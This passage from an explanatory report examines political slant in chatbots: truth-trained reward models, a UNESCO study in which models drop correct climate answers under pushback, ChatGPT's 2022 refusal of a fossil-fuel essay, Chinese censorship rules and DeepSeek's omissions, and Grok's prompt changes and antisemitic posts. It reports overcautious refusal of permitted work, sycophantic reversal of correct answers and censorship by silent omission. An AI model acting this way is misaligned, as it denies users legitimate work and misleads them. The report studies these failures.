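The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The truth-trained models leaned left more strongly on labor unions than on climate, where one would most expect facts to separate the parties, at least in the United States. They also preferred the right-leaning side on taxes and the death penalty. Many of the statements are about what governments should do, such as whether the law should require paid family leave, and factual questions about science or films can't settle that.

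The models may instead have learned superficial cues. Several of the false FEVER statements that the researchers print use sweeping or negative wording. One says that Usain Bolt is "incapable" of competing in sports, and another that a film has "only ever" had women actresses. A model could learn to give such wording low scores without learning anything about truth. If right-leaning statements used it more often, they would score lower because of their wording. One right-leaning statement does say that marriage should "only" be between a man and a woman.

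To test for such cues, the researchers trained a much simpler model whose only input was individual words and sequences of two or three words. On the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, its political lean was similar to that of the reward models, so wording is the most likely explanation there. On the other three sets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs, so simple wording is unlikely to explain most of the slant. However, the test would miss cues that depend on a whole sentence, such as a generous or restrictive tone.

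The slant could also have been in Pythia from the start. Pythia learned from the Pile, the most left-leaning of the four pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues compared. From that text, Pythia may have come to associate left-leaning positions with writing that states accepted facts. Training it to reward facts could then bring out the association. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining may explain the differences between topics.

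Evidence on the politics of base models is mixed, however. Rozado found that they lean mildly left, while an earlier study cited by Fulay and colleagues found that they started further to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. The Fulay experiment can't resolve this because base models don't produce reward scores, so there was no score from before the training to compare with.

The effect of model size doesn't settle the question either, because a larger model may be better at recognizing truth but may also be better at picking up subtle cues or the politics of its pretraining text.

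To narrow down the cause, researchers could train the same reward model to prefer false statements. If it still leaned left, neither the truth of the statements nor cues linked to it could explain the lean. They could also start from base models with the same design but different pretraining text. If the lean varied with the text, pretraining would be the likely source.

Even without an explanation for the finding, developers can learn from it that removing political items from the training examples does not guarantee a politically neutral reward model, and that a left-leaning reward model is not proof that somebody chose political examples. But the study tested only reward models and did not measure how much of the lean would reach a chatbot trained with one.

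### Correct answers that models gave up

A chatbot can also give a wrong answer about the climate even when its training data contained the right one. University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, published evidence of this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented at the COP31 climate conference on November 16, 2026. It covers up to 33 leading models, so it is a much better guide to current chatbots than either of the 2024 experiments.

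According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. They did worse when a task needed more reasoning. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

Questions about combining policies were harder still. The researchers asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, and checked the answers against En-ROADS, a simulation of energy and climate policy. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models were right 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The models did relatively well on the effects of individual policies, according to *AI models abandon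 climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026).

The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models. They increased the pressure from simple disagreement to claims of expertise and finally to invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some models ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*).

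After a fall of that size, a model that started at 90% would still answer 55% to 59% of questions correctly. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so as soon as the user disagreed, before the user had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. It differs from what happened in Fore and colleagues' experiment, where training on false claims changed the model's weights and made it answer neutral questions incorrectly. In the UNESCO tests, the models first answered correctly and then reversed their answers in response to the user's messages, while their weights stayed the same. Missing or false climate data therefore can't be the main reason for the reversals.

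A more likely reason is that developers train chatbots to give answers people like. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told reporters that models are "incentivised to agree with their user", which she called a design flaw. The tests are consistent with that explanation but can't prove it, because questioning finished models doesn't reveal which part of training produced a behavior. Pretraining text may also contribute, because it includes many conversations in which one person defers to another.

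Training data does appear to explain other results in the same report. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Kitson reports that performance in each language depends on the quality and quantity of training text available in that language. More and better Swahili text could narrow the gap with English, but it would probably do little to stop a chatbot from abandoning a correct answer when a user objects.

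Tests of political slant can also miss sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot will agree with a user who doubts climate science and with another who exaggerates its findings. These errors could cancel out in an average score, even though both users would be misinformed. OpenAI's definition of bias partly covers this problem because it includes amplifying the user's political stance.

To correct the problem, a developer could reward a chatbot for keeping its answer when a user objects without a good reason. Rewarding it for keeping its answer after every objection would be a mistake, because users are sometimes right. If a chatbot gives 1.1 °C as today's warming and a user points to the newer measurements, it should change its answer.

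## Refusals and moderation rules: ChatGPT on fossil fuels, DeepSeek on Chinese politics

In the UNESCO tests, chatbots gave correct answers about the climate and then abandoned them when users objected. Chatbots also withhold answers without any objection from users, either because the model declines the request or because the company's service blocks it. In 2022, ChatGPT would not write an essay in favor of fossil fuels, apparently against OpenAI's own guidelines. Chinese chatbots withhold answers to questions about Chinese politics, as the law requires.

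### Telling a refusal from a filter

A model learns to refuse during fine-tuning. Developers show it examples of requests followed by a polite refusal, or reward it for refusing, and it then tends to refuse similar requests. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies it too.

An output filter usually runs on the company's servers, where it checks the text for banned words or runs it through a classifier, so someone who downloads only the model's weights does not get the filter.

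If a developer has released a model's weights, outsiders can ask the developer's chatbot and a downloaded copy the same questions. If both refuse, the cause is probably training. If only the developer's chatbot refuses, the cause is probably something the service adds, such as a filter or a system prompt. The comparison is fair only if both run the same version of the model with similar settings. A copy hosted by another company is less reliable evidence, because that company may add instructions or filters.

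### The fossil-fuel essay

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Alex Epstein, the author of *Fossil Future*, asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph "argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness". It refused. Epstein tweeted that ChatGPT now prohibited arguments for fossil fuels, although it "used to offer them", and that its suggested alternatives left out nuclear energy.

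A writer at the blog Chicago Boyz tried Epstein's prompt a couple of days later and got "a pretty decent essay" on the benefits of fossil fuels, such as affordability and energy security. Another user, who had asked for the case for continuing to use fossil fuels, got similar points. But when the blogger tried the prompt again, ChatGPT refused, saying that such an essay went "against scientific consensus and the principles of sustainability" (Chicago Boyz, *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*). Fox News' *Tucker Carlson* also reports that ChatGPT's response to the question changed after December to a refusal that cited sustainability and the environment.

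Outsiders could not compare ChatGPT with a downloaded copy because OpenAI had not released the weights. However, the refusals mentioned the specific request and varied in wording, which suggests that they came from the model rather than from a filter with a stock message. The refusals may have been inconsistent because ChatGPT generates text partly at random, so a request near the edge of what it has learned to refuse can succeed on one attempt and be refused on another. OpenAI may also have updated the model between attempts.

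Pedro Domingos, a computer science professor, called ChatGPT "a woke parrot". He told The College Fix that the original version had been more neutral and that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology".

OpenAI's written rules are evidence against part of that claim. In February 2023, the company published guidelines on controversial topics, dated July 2022 and updated in December 2022. According to Fortune (2023), the guidelines listed "an argument for using more fossil fuels" as an example of what ChatGPT could provide. In the fuller wording reproduced by TechYes, the model was supposed to comply with such a request "without qualifiers". The model should generally write an argument for any position unless the request was inflammatory or dangerous, which meant promoting things like genocide or slavery.

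The example is so close to Epstein's prompt that OpenAI may have added it in response to his complaint. If so, the guidelines don't show what the company wanted before he complained. But by the time OpenAI published them, a refusal like the one Epstein got was a mistake by the company's own standard.

Such a mistake could easily happen without anyone at OpenAI deciding that ChatGPT should oppose fossil fuels. If a model learns from its training examples to decline requests that could cause harm, and much of its pretraining text describes fossil fuels as harmful, it may treat a request for an essay in their favor as harmful too. The slant would still result from OpenAI's choices, since the company chose the examples and released the model.

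### Refusing a policy argument and refusing a falsehood

ChatGPT treated a policy question as a factual one when it appealed to scientific consensus. Whether people would be happier with more fossil fuels depends partly on how someone weighs cheap energy now against climate damage later, and on whose happiness counts. A writer could accept all the IPCC's findings on the cause of warming and still argue that a country without reliable electricity should build gas plants.

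An essay arguing that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the Earth would be different, because its main claim is false. A chatbot could reasonably decline to write it, or describe its supporters' arguments and explain where the evidence contradicts them. Declining would be consistent with an accuracy standard, but accuracy didn't require refusing Epstein's request.

Under the standard of matched requests, the refusal was biased if ChatGPT would have written ten paragraphs in favor of using less fossil fuel. Epstein and the bloggers asked for only one side, so neither his complaint nor their tests show whether it would have.

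The "without qualifiers" rule also has a risk, because an essay arguing for a reasonable policy may falsely claim that warming has stopped. A developer therefore needs to let the user choose the position but require the essay's factual claims to match the evidence.

### What the Model Spec says now

OpenAI later set out its approach in the Model Spec. In a February 2025 update, it endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the new version as calling a refusal to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes another section, which told the model to fairly represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources "without imposing an editorial stance".

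Under these rules, a user who asks what to think about fossil fuels should get the main viewpoints, and one who asks for an argument should get the argument. The Spec also said that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". That covers Epstein's essay, but "generally" allows exceptions. In a study that compared people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI used the quoted sentence as an example when warning that different models may interpret the Spec differently.

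OpenAI also has its own interests in these cases. One goal in its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". Refusing a political request or fulfilling it can damage the company's reputation, though with different people.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One is faithfulness to human intent, which favors writing the fossil-fuel essay. Another is minimizing harm, which could lead a cautious model to refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and points out that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

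Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so it probably still favors writing the essay. American models also rarely refused matched requests in Anthropic's test, but the test covered many topics and doesn't show how often a model would refuse Epstein's exact prompt.

### China's limits on data and on refusals

In China, the government decides which political answers are unacceptable and makes companies responsible for preventing them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) describes the main regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion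 has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS.

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical requirements based on these principles. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

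The standard restricts training data at several points. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not collect from that source. It must check the text again after collection, with the same limit. It must then filter everything it keeps, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. At least 96% of the items in a final manual check must be acceptable, and at least 98% in an automated one.

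"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, many of which have little to do with politics, such as pornography, age discrimination and copyright infringement. But the list begins with subverting state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. CSET notes that a draft of a related standard for training data treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

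The 5% limit applies to the whole source, so it can exclude far more than the forbidden text. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles criticized the Chinese government in ways the rules forbid, the company would also lose the other 94%, including sports results and science reporting. At 4%, the company could use the newspaper and filter out only the forbidden articles.

The standard also requires testers to put at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank to the finished model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. It defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any other processing, so a company can't meet this requirement with an output filter alone and has to change the model itself, for example through fine-tuning.

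The rules on refusals use two more sets of questions, with at least 300 drawn from each:

- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, or 285 out of 300.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, or 15 out of 300. These must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs".

A model that declines every question about China would fail the test because the standard limits unnecessary refusals, and so would a model that answers with forbidden criticism. A company can pass by training its model to answer in acceptable terms, so the standard gives companies a reason to replace visible refusals with answers that favor the government.

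It is unclear how strictly the authorities enforce these rules. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models. Pan and Xu cite signs of enforcement, including a regulator's 2025 campaign. The regulator reported that BaiChuan, a Chinese AI company, had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

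### Refusals and errors in nine models

Pan and Xu tested how Chinese and non-Chinese models answer political questions. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. They tested three of the Chinese models in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

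The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
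| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The difference in refusals is large and consistent, but the difference in errors is much less so, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than the GPT models. DeepSeek's 22% error rate stands out. Some of its errors could be ordinary mistakes about obscure people, but a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain the rate, because DeepSeek was the newest and most capable of the four Chinese models.

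Waight and colleagues found that state media in the training data make models more favorable to China's government, so training data might also explain why Chinese models refuse more often. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in English as well as Chinese. Models refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The GPT models also almost never refused in Chinese, so learning from Chinese text does not by itself make a model refuse.

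The researchers also looked at the 30 least sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, which people in China can discuss publicly within limits. On these, the Chinese models refused much less often and came closer to the others. If weaker technology or different customers explained the refusals, the gap should have been similar on all questions.

ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least often. This is consistent with regulation causing refusals, but ChatGLM's origin in academic research could also explain it, and one model isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that the rules caused the censorship.

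The results are also dated, because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and companies have since replaced every model they tested. More recently, when Waight and colleagues repeated their language comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about as many questions as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Near-zero refusal rates for GPT models therefore don't show that every American chatbot answers freely about politics.

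Refusal counts can also mislead when the prompts include harmful requests. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics. Many of these were requests for something harmful in a Chinese setting. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek on these prompts would have counted ordinary safety refusals as political censorship.

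### Is DeepSeek's censorship in the model or the service?

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so researchers can look for the source of its censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censors political answers even when people run it on their own computers, where DeepSeek's servers can't filter its output. At least part of the censorship is therefore in the weights.

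To study it, they collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They removed any that three non-Chinese models flagged as harmful, then kept only the roughly 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but for these prompts it skipped the reasoning and either gave a stock statement in favor of China's position (97.3% of cases) or openly refused (2.7%). Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 wrote that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that it looked forward to "complete reunification".

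Because the researchers kept only censored replies, these percentages don't measure how often R1 censors. Most of the censored replies look like answers rather than refusals, as one would expect from a company trying to satisfy a limit on refusals. R1 came out before the national standard, although the standard grew out of technical guidance from February 2024, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

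Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for both filtering and omission in DeepSeek's own service. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives material censored in China. They sent the requests in February and March 2025 through the API, which connects other companies' software to the model.

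For 12 topics (1.9%), the service returned no reasoning and no answer. Four of these requests produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", a clear sign of a filter. The other eight came back blank, which could be due to a filter or a technical fault.

For the remaining topics, the researchers compared R1's reasoning with its final answer, using this score:

(topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

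If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. For 72 topics (11.1%), the score was zero, meaning the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer did not mention it. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, which included global warming and the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, produced a blocked reply or a score of zero.

Omission was six times as common as blocking. Since the relevant words were in the reasoning, a lack of training data can't explain why they were missing from the answer. But the score is crude, because an answer that discussed the topic in other words would also score zero, and one that named the topic but left out everything awkward about it could score 100.

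To see what else was missing, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the answer. Compared with V3's answers, R1's played down transparency, government accountability and people organizing for a cause, and sometimes contained more official language. V3 may have a slant of its own, so the comparison probably misses some omissions. The differences could also come from DeepSeek's service altering R1's answers after the reasoning is finished.

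*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the model's effects from the service's, and its results suggest the opposite of what Naseh and colleagues found. It put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of a mostly Western group of models. R1's answers differed significantly in every category, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, both versions answered much like the other models.

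The AWS result and Naseh and colleagues' findings are compatible if the model's weights contain some censorship and DeepSeek's service adds more. On its own, the AWS result suggests that the service causes most of the censorship, but a score averaged over 100 questions could miss censorship that affects only some prompts. Naseh and colleagues searched for prompts that R1 censors and found thousands, which is possible even if R1 answers most political questions normally. AWS may also run the model with different instructions. Confirming that the weights and the service both contribute would require putting the same questions to both versions under the same settings.

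The answer matters to businesses outside China that build products on DeepSeek's weights. They can run the model without DeepSeek's filter, but they may unknowingly pass on the model's stock answers.

### What a user can notice

Epstein could complain about ChatGPT within minutes because it told him it would not write the essay. He could then rephrase the request, try another chatbot or write the essay himself. The omission of nuclear power from ChatGPT's list of alternatives was harder to spot. Epstein writes about energy for a living, but another reader might have assumed the list was complete.

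Chinese chatbots also restrict conversations in ways that are obvious to users. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the topic and then erased the conversation from their history. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would notice the refusal but might not guess the reason.

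Other answers from Chinese models gave no such warning. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another explained how China manages the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu point out that people who ask a chatbot for basic facts are the most likely to be misled, since they have nothing to compare the answer with.

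R1's visible reasoning lets users check whether the answer omits something that the reasoning included. They can't do this with the stock statements, for which R1 writes no reasoning, or in the many products that show only a model's final answer.

Researchers can use a program to count apologies in thousands of answers, but to find an omission, someone has to know what a full answer would contain. A developer or government that judged chatbots by their refusal rates alone would therefore give a better score to a model that left things out instead of refusing.

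## Grok: changed instructions and a plan to rewrite the training data

Outsiders had to infer what OpenAI and DeepSeek had done to their chatbots from the chatbots' answers. They know more about Grok because xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025 and the company's owner, Elon Musk, often announces the changes he wants on X, the social network he also owns. Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and get a short public reply.

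xAI says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". By the standard of evidence, seeking the truth is a good aim, and it could justify changing a widely accepted answer that was wrong. Whether xAI has followed it depends on which answers the company changed and what replaced them.

### Musk's complaint about the internet

Musk has long blamed Grok's slant on its training text. After the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers, Musk replied that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reports. In February 2025 he wrote that such ideas were "tough to remove" even from Grok, "because there is so much woke content on the internet", as quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. That July he added that "the right doesn't write very much", according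 to Maginative.

Musk is probably right about the amount of left-leaning text, since left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every open training set that Ceron and colleagues examined. But these counts don't show which documents are false. "Woke" could refer to errors or to left-leaning text, and deleting one would remove different documents than deleting the other.

### Grok 3's climate answers

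In May 2025 Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok 3 whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. Grok gave the findings of NASA and of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, alongside claims from people who play down the risks. A reporter from E&E News then asked the same question three times. In one reply, Grok called climate change "a serious threat with urgent aspects", but added that "its immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". In another, it criticized "extreme rhetoric on both sides".

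Dessler, who has tested chatbots for years, told Scientific American, which republished the E&E News report, that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and earlier versions of Grok all gave the scientific consensus. He said many of Grok 3's arguments were "well trodden denier talking points". That criticism fits some of Grok 3's answers better than others.

It best fits Grok's claims about the cause of warming. Data for Good, a French nonprofit, estimated that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time, and its president said that no other major model did so. Some of the claims attributed warming to natural variability or solar cycles, which is wrong on the evidence. The article doesn't report how many questions Data for Good asked or how it decided what was misleading, so the 10% is only a rough guide.

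Grok said of future warming that some climate models show "gradual changes over centuries, not imminent collapse". Some changes, such as the melting of ice sheets, take centuries. But warming is measurable from one decade to the next, so an answer that mentions only the slow changes is misleading.

Dessler asked about seriousness, which is partly a matter of judgement, and Grok's claim that urgency depends on perspective and geography is defensible. Grok also said that the planet would endure while farming, infrastructure and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks, and the article concedes that many scientists would agree. ChatGPT's reply to the same question included "urgent action is required", a policy recommendation that also goes beyond the science.

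Grok also cited Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of climate policy, for the view that adapting to warming is cheaper than cutting emissions drastically. That view belongs in a balanced answer about policy, alongside the evidence on costs, but the question was whether climate change was dangerous, which the cost of adaptation doesn't answer.

Nobody outside xAI knows why the answers changed. Dessler guessed that Grok "was specifically programmed" to give both sides, according to NCSE's *What We're Up Against*. Grok's response to E&E News said that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify climate scepticism. This is weak evidence because chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable. xAI did not reply to the reporter.

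### The same questions under different prompts

xAI changed the public Grok's instructions repeatedly in 2025. The dates below come from Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

| 2025 | Change to the system prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Users discovered it, and xAI removed it |
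| May | Told Grok how to respond about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok raised the subject in replies about baseball and taxes |
| July 6 | Told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and to make "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated | Some answers moved right |
| July 8 | Dropped the "politically incorrect" line | xAI was responding to antisemitic posts by Grok |
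| July 11 | Told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media | More answers moved right |
| July 15 | Restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | |

An xAI engineer blamed the February change on an employee who had made it without Musk's involvement. The company called the May change unauthorized and began publishing its prompts in response.

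The New York Times measured the effect of these instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions through its API and repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). These figures don't show how far each answer moved.

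This is good evidence that instructions alone can change a chatbot's political slant. If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, retraining can't explain the differences. The test is less reliable as a record of what users saw on X, because the public Grok also draws on the posts around it.

The leftward movement suggests xAI could not fully control the result. An instruction to distrust the media does not specify a position on abortion, so the model may fall back on positions it learned in training.

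The Times also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without the public prompt. The Decoder calls its answers "much more neutral" and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. But ChatGPT leans left in most tests, so being close to ChatGPT doesn't make an answer neutral. The difference between the two versions of Grok does show that much of the public version's rightward slant came from its instructions.

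Some of the changed answers were matters of opinion. A user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilization was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). Neither answer is a fact Grok could have looked up, so truth-seeking can't justify the change.

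Grok was also asked a factual question, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, it would not say "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim, according to The Decoder, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Deaths and incidents are different measures, so both statements could be true, and a truthful answer would give both figures.

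Around the time the instructions changed, Grok also treated matched questions about the two parties unequally. A user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, and Grok said it would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Asked the same about Republicans, it said no but mentioned some risks. The exchange appears in *No, Grok, No* (Mowshowitz, 2025). One user suspected the search system, since a chatbot that relies on one partisan source will repeat that source's conclusions regardless of its prompt. But Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI, quoted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), blamed the new prompt.

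### The posts of July 8

On July 8, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X. In one, it claimed that people with surnames like "Steinberg" are often involved in far-left activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. That evening xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter.

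xAI later apologized and explained what it thought had gone wrong. Its staff had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and they identified three, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company attributed them to "deprecated code" in a recent update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

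This account would explain why, in all the reports Mowshowitz had seen, the behavior appeared in the public Grok but not in the private version, which people used in its own tab. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would do the most harm in public arguments, where users were also trying to provoke Grok.

Others doubted that a prompt could be the whole cause. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who once worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. He told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that if one line of a prompt was all that had prevented Nazi rhetoric, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Mowshowitz was confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected fine-tuning. But both commented before xAI gave its explanation, and they had in mind the published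 line about "politically incorrect" claims, while xAI blamed different lines.

Their doubts still matter, because a prompt does not teach a model to write Nazi rhetoric. Grok probably learned to do that from its training text, and its fine-tuning did not reliably stop it. The new lines are a plausible trigger, but outsiders can't tell how much a change in training contributed, and they largely have to trust xAI's account of its experiments.

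A slant can also appear without any instruction. Grok 4, released on July 9, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder reports that its system prompt contained no instruction to do this and called for sources representing all parties. AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts only for certain questions. When asked whom it supported in the New York mayoral election, Grok wrote that one candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to SpaceDaily.

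xAI's explanation, which Willison also quotes, was that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI adjusted the prompt to stop this. Someone who had read only the original prompt would not have predicted the behavior.

### The plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025 Musk proposed a much larger change. xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. Musk argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

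The plan to rewrite the training data addresses a real weakness, since quality filters like the one Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt let falsehoods through. A careful rewrite could correct a page that presents an old warming figure as current.

But the model doing the rewriting might have learned some of the errors it was supposed to correct. Where it was wrong, it could put the same mistake into many documents that had previously disagreed. The next model would then be trained on that mistake repeated across seemingly independent sources, much like scripted state news. The risk is serious, given how many wrong answers Llama 2 gave after Fore and colleagues fine-tuned it on false climate claims.

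Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. Czopek found claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths, and Axios found Holocaust denial. xAI would have had to check every suggestion against independent evidence.

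Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but she expected xAI might try it. An AI developer who posts as Roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested the cheaper method of fine-tuning on thousands of well-written answers to touchy questions. Roon thought that prompting alone would leave a model full of contradictions, because prompts can't easily override a worldview learned in training. The mixed results of the Times test are consistent with Roon's view.

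### What xAI is known to have done

The prompt changes are well documented, but much less is public about the training data. Musk has said that xAI selects Grok's data, for example to improve its legal knowledge and to remove text written by language models. Snoswell writes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that nobody outside the company knows whether it used the "divisive facts" or how it checked them. Removing machine-written text seems inconsistent with a plan to have Grok rewrite the whole corpus, since the result would be machine-written.

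Grok 4 came out less than three weeks after Musk announced the plan. He said a model of that generation would do the rewriting, so any effect would show up in a later model. xAI did not disclose Grok 4's training data or methods at launch, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. There is no public evidence that the company has since retrained a model on a rewritten corpus. If it has, the retraining did not make Grok lean right overall, since Grok 4.3 still leaned left in the Washington Post's 2026 test.

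More is public about Grok's fine-tuning. Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI told its "AI tutors", the people who assess Grok's answers, to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Conservatives are usually the ones who complain about these, so tutors who looked only for them would correct the answers in one political direction.

Other instructions to the tutors were sound. Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't. A tutor following the second rule should have marked down any answer that treated solar cycles as a serious rival explanation for recent warming.

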